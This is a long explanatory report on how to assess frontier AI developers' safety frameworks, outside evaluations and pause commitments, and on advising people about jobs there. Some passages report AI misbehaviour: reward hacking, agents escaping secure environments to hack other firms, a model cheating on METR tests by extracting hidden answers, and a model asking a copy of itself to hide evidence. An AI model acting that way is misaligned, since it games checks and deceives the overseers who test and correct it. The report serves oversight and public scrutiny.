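# How to judge the safety practices of frontier AI developers, and when to advise people not to work for one

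## What is being judged, and who needs the answer

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Governments, researchers and many of the companies accept that such models could contribute to severe harm. A novice might use one to make a biological weapon, a criminal might use one to attack critical computer systems, and a model running as an autonomous agent might escape its developer's control. Developers differ in how hard they look for these dangers and in what they do when they find them. Outsiders have tried to compare developers since 2023, and their comparisons now bear on whether people who worry about AI should work for these companies. In this report, "advice against employment" means a public recommendation not to take or keep some or all jobs at a named developer. Such advice rests partly on a judgement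 of the company's safety practices, but that judgement alone does not justify it.

### The companies at the frontier in late 2026

Frontier AI developers can be defined by the capability of their models or by the computing power used to train them. The safety commitments that companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 use capability. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so the threshold rises as the field advances (reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) uses computing power. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, including later fine-tuning (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The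 heavier duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*).

A count of operations is easier to audit than a claim about capability, but it becomes outdated, because a company that uses computing more efficiently can come close to the frontier without crossing the legal threshold. The California legislature foresaw this problem and told the state's Department of Technology to advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether the definitions still fit.

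Neither definition lists the companies it covers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the safety practices of nine: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, chose them by their standing on a public leaderboard in April 2026 and their continued investment. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral is the only European one. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment.

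By November the leading models had changed again. In *AI #195*, the newsletter writer Zvi reported new models from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) and OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) that tied on one composite measure of capability and were three points apart on another, as well as releases from Google and Alibaba's Qwen team. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong on any list of frontier developers for late 2026. The other six are close enough to the frontier, or invest enough in reaching it, that a comparison without them would leave out some of the weakest practices in the industry. Borderline cases outside the nine include Nvidia and the Chinese company Moonshot, which both release capable models.

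### Four kinds of evidence

A **safety framework** is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents, and *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says Anthropic appears to have influenced them. Most frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer must take a stated action. One of Anthropic's, for example, was the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical education who want to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed stronger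 security and limits on use. Many frameworks also contained a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards are not in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, of which nine gave conditions for halting release and eight for halting development.

The Seoul commitments turned a practice of a few companies into something like an industry norm. Sixteen companies signed, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If no mitigation could keep a model below those thresholds, the company would "not … develop or deploy a model or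 system at all". The commitments include no inspector or penalty, and companies may change their approach if they explain the change publicly. In February 2025, shortly before the French summit, MLex (2025) reported four more signatories: Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by the end of 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu, while IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the commitments.

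Since January 2026, SB 53 has legally required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Frameworks change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026, so a criticism of "the policy" means little unless the critic says which version it refers to.

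**Outside evaluations** are tests of a developer's models, or checks of its safety claims, by organisations that the developer does not own. Without them, readers depend on the system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise how far third parties took part in their risk assessments, but sets no minimum. An Illinois law that takes effect at the start of 2027 adds independent audits. Some evaluators test models uninvited, as the start-up Gray Swan did when it launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarised the results. One benchmark measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash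 in 62.8%. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the best result against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the material that the model reads. A tester who used only one model and one benchmark could have ranked Google at the top or the bottom, so a few results are not enough to judge a company.

**Staffing** matters because somebody has to carry out the commitments in a company's safety framework. Safety staff are employees whose main work is to reduce risks from the company's models, including those in security and policy roles aimed at severe risks. Their number, seniority, authority and reasons for leaving all bear on whether the company can meet its commitments. Departures are hard to interpret when former staff cannot speak freely. Until May 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign non-disparagement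 agreements, which are contracts that forbid current or former employees to criticise the company. Those who signed could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. OpenAI ended the practice after a public outcry, but former employees' silence before then is poor evidence that they were content.

The **incident record** consists of the known cases in which a developer's systems caused or nearly caused harm, together with the developer's response. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes serious cases from the summer of 2026, in which AI agents belonging to OpenAI and to Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Such cases test a safety framework in a way that no document review can. Incident totals are less useful, because they depend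 on how incidents are collected and don't measure any one company's safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 the year before, but that database relies on submissions that lean towards English-language media and prominent cases. An automated OECD monitor, which collects news in many languages, recorded 435 in January 2026 alone.

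### Safer, safe enough, and right for one person

Someone who asks whether a developer is "safe" may be asking a relative question, which developer is safer than its rivals. Anyone who applies the same tests to every company can try to answer that. They may be asking an absolute question, whether any of the companies is safe enough, which requires a standard from outside the group. Or they may be asking a personal question, whether a particular person should take or keep a particular job.

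The absolute question is harder than the relative one because people disagree about the standard. SB 53 sets only part of a standard. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it gives no figure for how likely such an incident may be before a company has to stop. Two readers can therefore agree on every fact about a developer and still disagree about whether it is safe enough, because one tolerates a probability that the other does not.

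Ranking first in the Index doesn't show that a company's safety practices are good enough. Anthropic came first in the summer 2026 edition with an overall grade of C+. The best grade any company received for existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities, was D+. Rankings can also stay the same when companies all weaken the same commitment. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do.

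The personal question can have a different answer from the other two. A security engineer might have an offer from a developer that ranks near the bottom and guards its model weights badly. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Preventing that theft reduces a severe risk whatever the company's other faults, and there may be more left to do there than at a rival whose security is already good. 80,000 Hours accepts this reasoning for information security and a few other roles aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk. The reasoning fails if managers ignore what the engineer finds. It also depends on replaceability, which is how far someone else would do the same work if she declined. Conversely, a researcher may have good reason to refuse a job making the top-ranked company's next model more capable,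 if he thinks nobody yet knows how to build such systems safely.

### Who uses the verdict

Applicants need the personal answer, and they are well placed to get it before they sign. They can ask what authority the role carries, who can overrule it and whether the contract restricts what they may say later, and they can turn the offer down. Employees know more than any outsider. They can press for changes internally, report to a regulator under the whistleblower protections in SB 53, or resign. A ranking matters less to them than whether the company follows its own framework.

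A career adviser's mistake can mislead many people at once. If a warning mainly keeps away applicants who care about safety, the company fills its posts with people who care less (adverse selection). An adviser may therefore be right that a company is not safe enough and still do harm by telling everyone to stay away. Among funders, a foundation can pay for outside evaluators or for safety research at universities, and an investor can attach conditions to money or withhold it. Knowing how companies compare is often enough for a funder choosing between them, but not for one deciding whether to support any of them.

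Journalists can reveal what companies have not published, and the Index drew on their investigations. They also turn rankings into headlines, where readers can easily take "safest" to mean "safe" rather than "safer than the others". *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) puts the word in quotation marks and mentions Anthropic's first place alongside reports linking its technology to a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. It also includes the response of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that he did not know how the system had been used and that such a use would not break the company's rules, because a human had made the final decision.

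Regulators have the least use for a ranking, since their task is to determine whether each company complies with the law. They do have the power to compel companies to comply. In New York, a new state office will oversee large developers, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A new research centre at Binghamton University will test advanced systems independently and help review the frameworks that companies submit. In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their models, quarterly unless a company sets another reasonable schedule.

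### What outsiders can see

Everyone else works mostly from what the companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It could not assess how much developers spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely publish this. It sent all nine companies a survey to fill such gaps, and five replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. A low grade for any of the other four may reflect poor practices, or ordinary ones that the company did not disclose.

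AI developers may be disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores how much developers reveal about their models, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from changes in the method, since the researchers added new indicators and companies, as Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) pointed out. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI. The index measures only openness, so IBM's high score does not mean its models are the safest.

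The new laws give outsiders limited help. The Seoul text already let companies withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm of releasing it would outweigh the benefit to society. SB 53 lets companies redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, although they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the state will produce an anonymised, aggregated annual summary, so an applicant may learn how many serious incidents the industry had but not whether any happened at the company that offered them a job.

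## Reading a safety framework and checking whether the company keeps it

A safety framework is easier to check than most of what developers publish, because outsiders can compare what the company said it would do with what it did. Five of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute grades have published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The other four, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, have only signed joint commitments.

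The five documents use different terms and mix firm promises with descriptions of work in progress. To find the promises, a reader can ask seven questions in order. Which risks does the company name? What threshold triggers action, and what action follows? Who decides, who can overrule them, and who checks? How may the company change the text?

Two clauses show how this works, one from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and one from version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026. Both concern AI that speeds up AI research, which could raise capabilities faster than anyone can build safeguards.

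### Seven questions and two clauses

Most developers name two to four kinds of risk, usually cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. The risks a framework leaves out matter too. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks or mentions cyber operations, and it doesn't explain why. Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, point this out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe. But Anthropic covers cyberattacks and nuclear weapons in a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet its legal duties. A critic who read only one document would get the company's position wrong.

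Companies also define severe harm differently. OpenAI's definition starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's starts at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in its compliance framework, but in its Responsible Scaling Policy it reserves "catastrophic risk" for far worse events, such as threats to human existence.

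OpenAI and Anthropic set unusually concrete thresholds. OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement includes making a generational advance, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Most companies are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that developers often write of "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".

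OpenAI's threshold is therefore about five times the earlier pace and Anthropic's is about twice, although the companies measure progress differently and from different years. The Future of Life Institute found no clear link between OpenAI's thresholds and particular tests, so OpenAI largely decides for itself whether a model has reached even a numerical threshold.

The required actions differ even more. Anthropic acts at a lower threshold than OpenAI but promises less. At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to "halt further development", but doesn't promise to withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets that it says are not hard commitments. It also lists practices such as monitoring its internal AI development and publishing a risk report with outside scrutiny. It recommends that every developer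 at this threshold provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but doesn't commit to providing one itself if other developers don't.

OpenAI's staff compile one report on a model's capabilities and another on the planned safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and recommends what to do. The company's leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and can decide without the group. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the company's safety policy.

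A reader should then look for a named body that can block a decision, which is a much stronger power than a right to receive reports. OpenAI's board may reverse a decision by the leadership. Anthropic needs approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, when a comparison with competitors' risks plays a major role in the decision to proceed. Google DeepMind's framework is less clear. It used to name three internal councils, but version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at the company, if any, can stop a release without executives' agreement.

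Outside checks are narrow at both companies. Each year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the model is both "highly capable" (a very high bar) and the subject of a report that Anthropic itself judges to be significantly redacted. OpenAI requires independent security audits for models at its High level, one below Critical, but Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to have anyone audit whether it follows its framework as a whole.

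The last question is what a company can change, with or without revising the text. Anthropic's board approves revisions, and the company publishes a changelog with the policy. OpenAI can adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers release, provided it acknowledges this publicly, does not raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A reader who only compared versions of the text would miss such an adjustment.

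### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, who did the work at the nonprofit SaferAI, put questions like these to all twelve developers that had published frameworks. Their assessment, from December 2025 and since revised, uses 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm.
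- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept, and the thresholds it sets.
- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, and monitoring.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge them, and who audits.

A developer gets 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. "We will" earns more than "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company or a critic can dispute any of them.

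| | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

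Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, and SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means little, because moving a single criterion from "partially" to "moderately" addressed raises that criterion's score by 25 points.

Some gaps are common across the industry. Nine of the twelve developers scored zero on looking for previously unidentified kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10%. None stated the risk it would accept as a probability combined with a severity. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven had no internal audit of AI risk, and only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. None promised to let outside evaluators publish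 their findings without interference.

The criterion on halting development when safeguards fall short counts for only about 3% of the overall score, so a company's total reveals little about how it did there. Anthropic scored 50% on this criterion, and a zero would have lowered its total by less than two points. Someone who cares most about pause commitments will learn more from the score on that criterion than from the total.

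The scores also measure only what companies have written. Meta came out a point ahead of Google DeepMind because it described its threat scenarios and its monitoring after release more explicitly, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Other raters, who also count research and system cards, put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. A company will therefore score too low if its internal practices are good but its document is thin, and too high if it writes a good document but follows it poorly.

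SaferAI has rated developers since 2024. Its first edition covered everything a company had published, including research papers, but later editions cover only the frameworks, so their scores are not comparable with those from 2024. By its July 2025 edition, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on, SaferAI was using 65 criteria and the scale from 0% to 100%. It updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The update matters because the figures above are for older versions of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all issued new versions in the first four months of 2026. Anyone who quotes a SaferAI score should therefore say which version of the framework it rates.

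### Whether nuclear and aviation standards fit

One can object that SaferAI's criteria don't suit AI because they adapt practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. Those industries built up their safety rules over decades, largely by learning from accidents, whereas AI developers have to prepare for capabilities that no model has yet shown and have no record of past failures from which to calculate the likelihood of a disaster. On this view, Anthropic's score of 34% reflects how young the field is and is little evidence of whether the company is careless. Rigid rules might even do harm if they tie a company to measures that turn out to be useless.

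Stelling and colleagues accept part of this. They call their standard aspirational and say low scores may be natural in such a new field. They chose it because regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They also think AI may leave less room to learn from accidents, because some of the possible harms are irreversible, capabilities can improve faster than safeguards, and a model might conceal what it can do during a test.

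The objection seems stronger for risk analysis than for governance. If a company copied the best commitment that any developer had made on each criterion, it would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. The paper attributes this gap to companies not adopting good governance practices that already exist, whereas nobody may yet know how to do some of the risk analysis. This seems right. A company can appoint a risk officer, set up an internal audit team and let a board committee stop a release without any advance in the science of AI, but it can't so easily state the probability that a future model will help someone make a pathogen. A low governance score is therefore a fairer criticism than a low score for risk analysis.

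Comparing developers with each other avoids the objection. A framework that combined the best existing score on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. But 16 of those 65 best scores belong to companies outside the five leading developers. Those companies may find ambitious promises easy to make, since their models are less likely to reach the point where the promises would take effect.

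### What happened to the pause commitments

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under that policy, it would pause if it could not put the required measures in place before a model reached the next level of capability.

The commitment always had an exception. In the first version, of September 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as if a reckless developer was heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund think the company nonetheless let people go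 on believing the commitment was binding.

In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Instead of starting from strong safeguards that it could weaken if competitors didn't match them, it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights became a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost.

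Anthropic's main reason is that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. It argued that if Anthropic alone stopped, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also argued that the old policy gave it a motive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive measures or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that the highest security standards are not currently achievable and that sufficient regulation looks unlikely.

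Instead of promising to pause, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, and explains why the company chose to continue. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and prefer a company that is honest about its limits to one that leaves in place a promise it won't honour. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since reporting a high risk will cause less alarm than breaking a pledge would. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

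The argument about motives is a good criticism of the old policy, but it applies to any threshold that triggers consequences a company would rather avoid. Removing the consequences is one remedy, and another would be to let an outsider decide whether a model has reached the threshold. The argument about competitors depends on whether the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which readers can't determine from its policy.

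Changes at the other three companies were less visible. Under version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind judged whether a risk was acceptable without reference to competitors. Under version 3.0, of September 2025, it can justify a release by arguing that the model adds little to the risk that competitors' models already pose. It also replaced a numerical threshold for accelerating AI research, about twice the 2020–2024 pace, with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, whereas Anthropic explained its own changes at length.

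OpenAI's framework lets it adjust safeguards when another developer releases a system that poses a comparable risk, presumably because its own restraint would then prevent less harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued more generally that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

The evidence on Meta is mixed. Meta promised in its earlier framework to stop development if safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under the April 2026 version, a model also counts as critical if continued development could substantially contribute to such a scenario, which is a lower threshold. The Future of Life Institute still lists Meta among the four companies that weakened or voided their pledges. If the institute is right, the weakening must be in what Meta promises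 to do once a model reaches the threshold.

These clauses interact. If one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, a second may argue that its own model adds little to the risk and relax its safeguards too. A third can then point to both to justify doing the same. Each company would have kept to its framework, but the overall risk would have risen. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not increase is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

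Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to check its finding against the documents. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the documents support the finding.

During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three wanted other leading companies, including those in China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to pause first.

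### What the law makes binding

California's SB 53 makes a large developer's voluntary safety promises legally binding but lets the developer decide what to promise. Its framework must describe its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, its safeguards, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law have matching clauses on thresholds, safeguards and release decisions, and the Illinois law also requires audits.

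Neither California nor New York sets the thresholds itself. A company that writes "we will stop training" takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by writing "we may consider additional measures". The law by itself therefore gives companies little reason to be precise, and a vague framework may reflect good legal advice as much as weak intentions.

The European Union asks for more substance. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing a code of practice and sending its framework to the EU's AI Office. Signatories agree to set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, justify them and add a safety margin. They also agree to base decisions to develop or release a model on whether the risk is acceptable, say which kinds of attacker their security is meant to stop, and give named people the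 responsibility and resources to manage risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines still has to comply with the Act.

Anthropic has both a compliance framework and a Responsible Scaling Policy. If regulators treat only the compliance framework as the one required by law, Anthropic could break a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking the law. Applicants who are impressed by a particular commitment should therefore ask which document contains it.

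### A claim that a developer broke its own framework

To check whether a company followed its framework when it released a model, a reader needs the version in force that day, the model's system card, and any changes the company made to the framework shortly before the release. Clear cases are rare, partly because so many clauses leave the decision to the company. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 framework described in detail the security needed for a model rated High but not for one rated Critical, so an outsider could not use it to judge whether a Critical model was secure enough.

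Stelling and colleagues report one case of a broken commitment, in which xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card after committing in its framework to share its evaluation results. They also report that Grok 4's performance on cyber tests exceeded thresholds that xAI had set in a draft of the framework. They don't include a response from xAI. The company has a partial defence, because the February framework was still a draft when it released Grok 4 in July 2025, and it published the final version in August.

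That final version was weaker. In the draft, xAI said that outside experts would test its safeguards and that it would notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In August it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications and "may" notify law enforcement. It also removed the thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded. It kept numerical limits for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, but a later model with the same cyber abilities would not have crossed any threshold.

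## Judging tests and audits by outside organisations

Comparing two versions of a framework can show that a company has removed a threshold, as xAI did. Most of a framework's promises are harder to check, because they concern tests, monitoring and release decisions that the company handles in private. Outside organisations can review some of this, and companies cite these reviews as evidence of good practice. But people use "external evaluation" for four different activities, and a company that has allowed one may have refused the other three.

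### What each kind of evaluation can show

The most familiar activity is testing a model, in which evaluators give it tasks, or try to get past its safeguards, and report how it did. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and describes them as open-ended work using the testers' own methods. For GPT-5, the testers looked at long autonomous tasks, deception, planning for laboratory work and offensive cybersecurity, among other things. Such a test covers only one version of one model, so readers can learn about the developer only indirectly, from how much access the testers got, whether their findings match the company's own claims, and whether the company's next model does better.

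Outsiders can also review the developer's own tests. They read the developer's argument that a model is safe enough and judge whether the evidence supports it. Such a review can show how carefully the developer reasons, whether it reports its results accurately, and whether it corrects mistakes when someone points them out. However, reviewers can't assess evidence that the developer withholds.

A compliance auditor looks for evidence that staff did what the company's own framework requires. Such audits are the most direct check on whether a developer keeps its promises, but they are rare. One example is Anthropic's yearly outside review of its main procedures. A company with a vague framework will pass easily, so a clean audit means little unless the reader knows what the company promised.

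Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months, using its systems and talking to its staff. They can study models that the company uses internally but hasn't released, read about incidents, and see how monitoring works in practice. They are better placed than anyone else to judge the developer as a whole, but they can examine only what the company agrees to. For example, a team that studies a single training run may learn nothing about whether managers overrule the safety staff.

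### A checklist, and two evaluations from 2026

Six questions help to show how much weight an evaluation can bear:

- **Which version did the evaluators test?** A company may change a model or its safeguards between the test and the release.
- **How long before release did they test it?** If they finish the day before, the company has little time to act on what they find.
- **What access did they have?** Someone who can switch off the safeguards, or read the model's reasoning, will find things that an ordinary user can't.
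- **Who paid?** Free use of a company's models counts as support too.
- **Who could edit or block publication?** A right to remove trade secrets is much narrower than a right to stop the whole report.
- **Did the result change a decision?** This reveals most about the developer, and evaluators often don't know the answer.

METR published two evaluations in spring and summer 2026 that suit the checklist. One tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The other reviewed Anthropic's argument, in its February 2026 Risk Report, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

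| | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), June 2026 | Risk Report (Anthropic), May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The final model and a "railfree" version | The February report, which covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models |
| Timing | Before release, for an unstated period | From 6 March, after the release of Opus 4.6 |
| Access | Both versions, the model's raw reasoning, some internal incidents, answers to a questionnaire | A non-public supplement, the questions from a staff survey, some results of internal monitoring |
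| Payment | None, but free access and model use | None, but free access and model use |
| Power to edit or block | OpenAI had to approve the text and could legally block some conclusions | Anthropic could redact the review or veto it, and did neither |
| Effect on a decision | No reported effect on the release | METR expected Anthropic to correct one survey result; the model was already in use |

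Formally, neither evaluation was independent of the company. METR used its limited freedom differently in the two cases, and each case shows something the table can't.

### Why the caveats on GPT-5.6 Sol matter

METR's main measure of capability is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) could not get a dependable figure for Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

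METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When METR counted the attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

So the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, with the same model and the same test runs. No scoring rule is obviously right. Marking a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if the model could have solved the task honestly. But a model that finds the answer in a hidden file has not shown that it can do the work, so a passing mark overstates its ability. METR added that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, and said it did not regard any of the three figures as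 robust.

Someone who quoted only one figure and left out the caveat could reach very different conclusions about how OpenAI compared with its rivals, depending on the figure they chose. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

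METR nonetheless concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on the developer's own numbers, and a reader who saw only "METR found the model below the threshold" would not know that.

The report also contains some evidence about OpenAI's practices. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring because the company had not trained the model to make its reasoning look better, had monitored internal use closely enough to notice the incidents, and had passed them on. METR thought that such a company would probably also notice something worse, such as a model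 systematically seeking power.

METR itself acknowledged that if OpenAI's next model misbehaves less, the company may have fixed the problem, or the model may have learned to avoid getting caught. METR thinks no one can tell which by testing a model before release, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

### A review that agreed with the conclusion and rejected the evidence

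According to Anthropic's Risk Report, Opus 4.6 scored near the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

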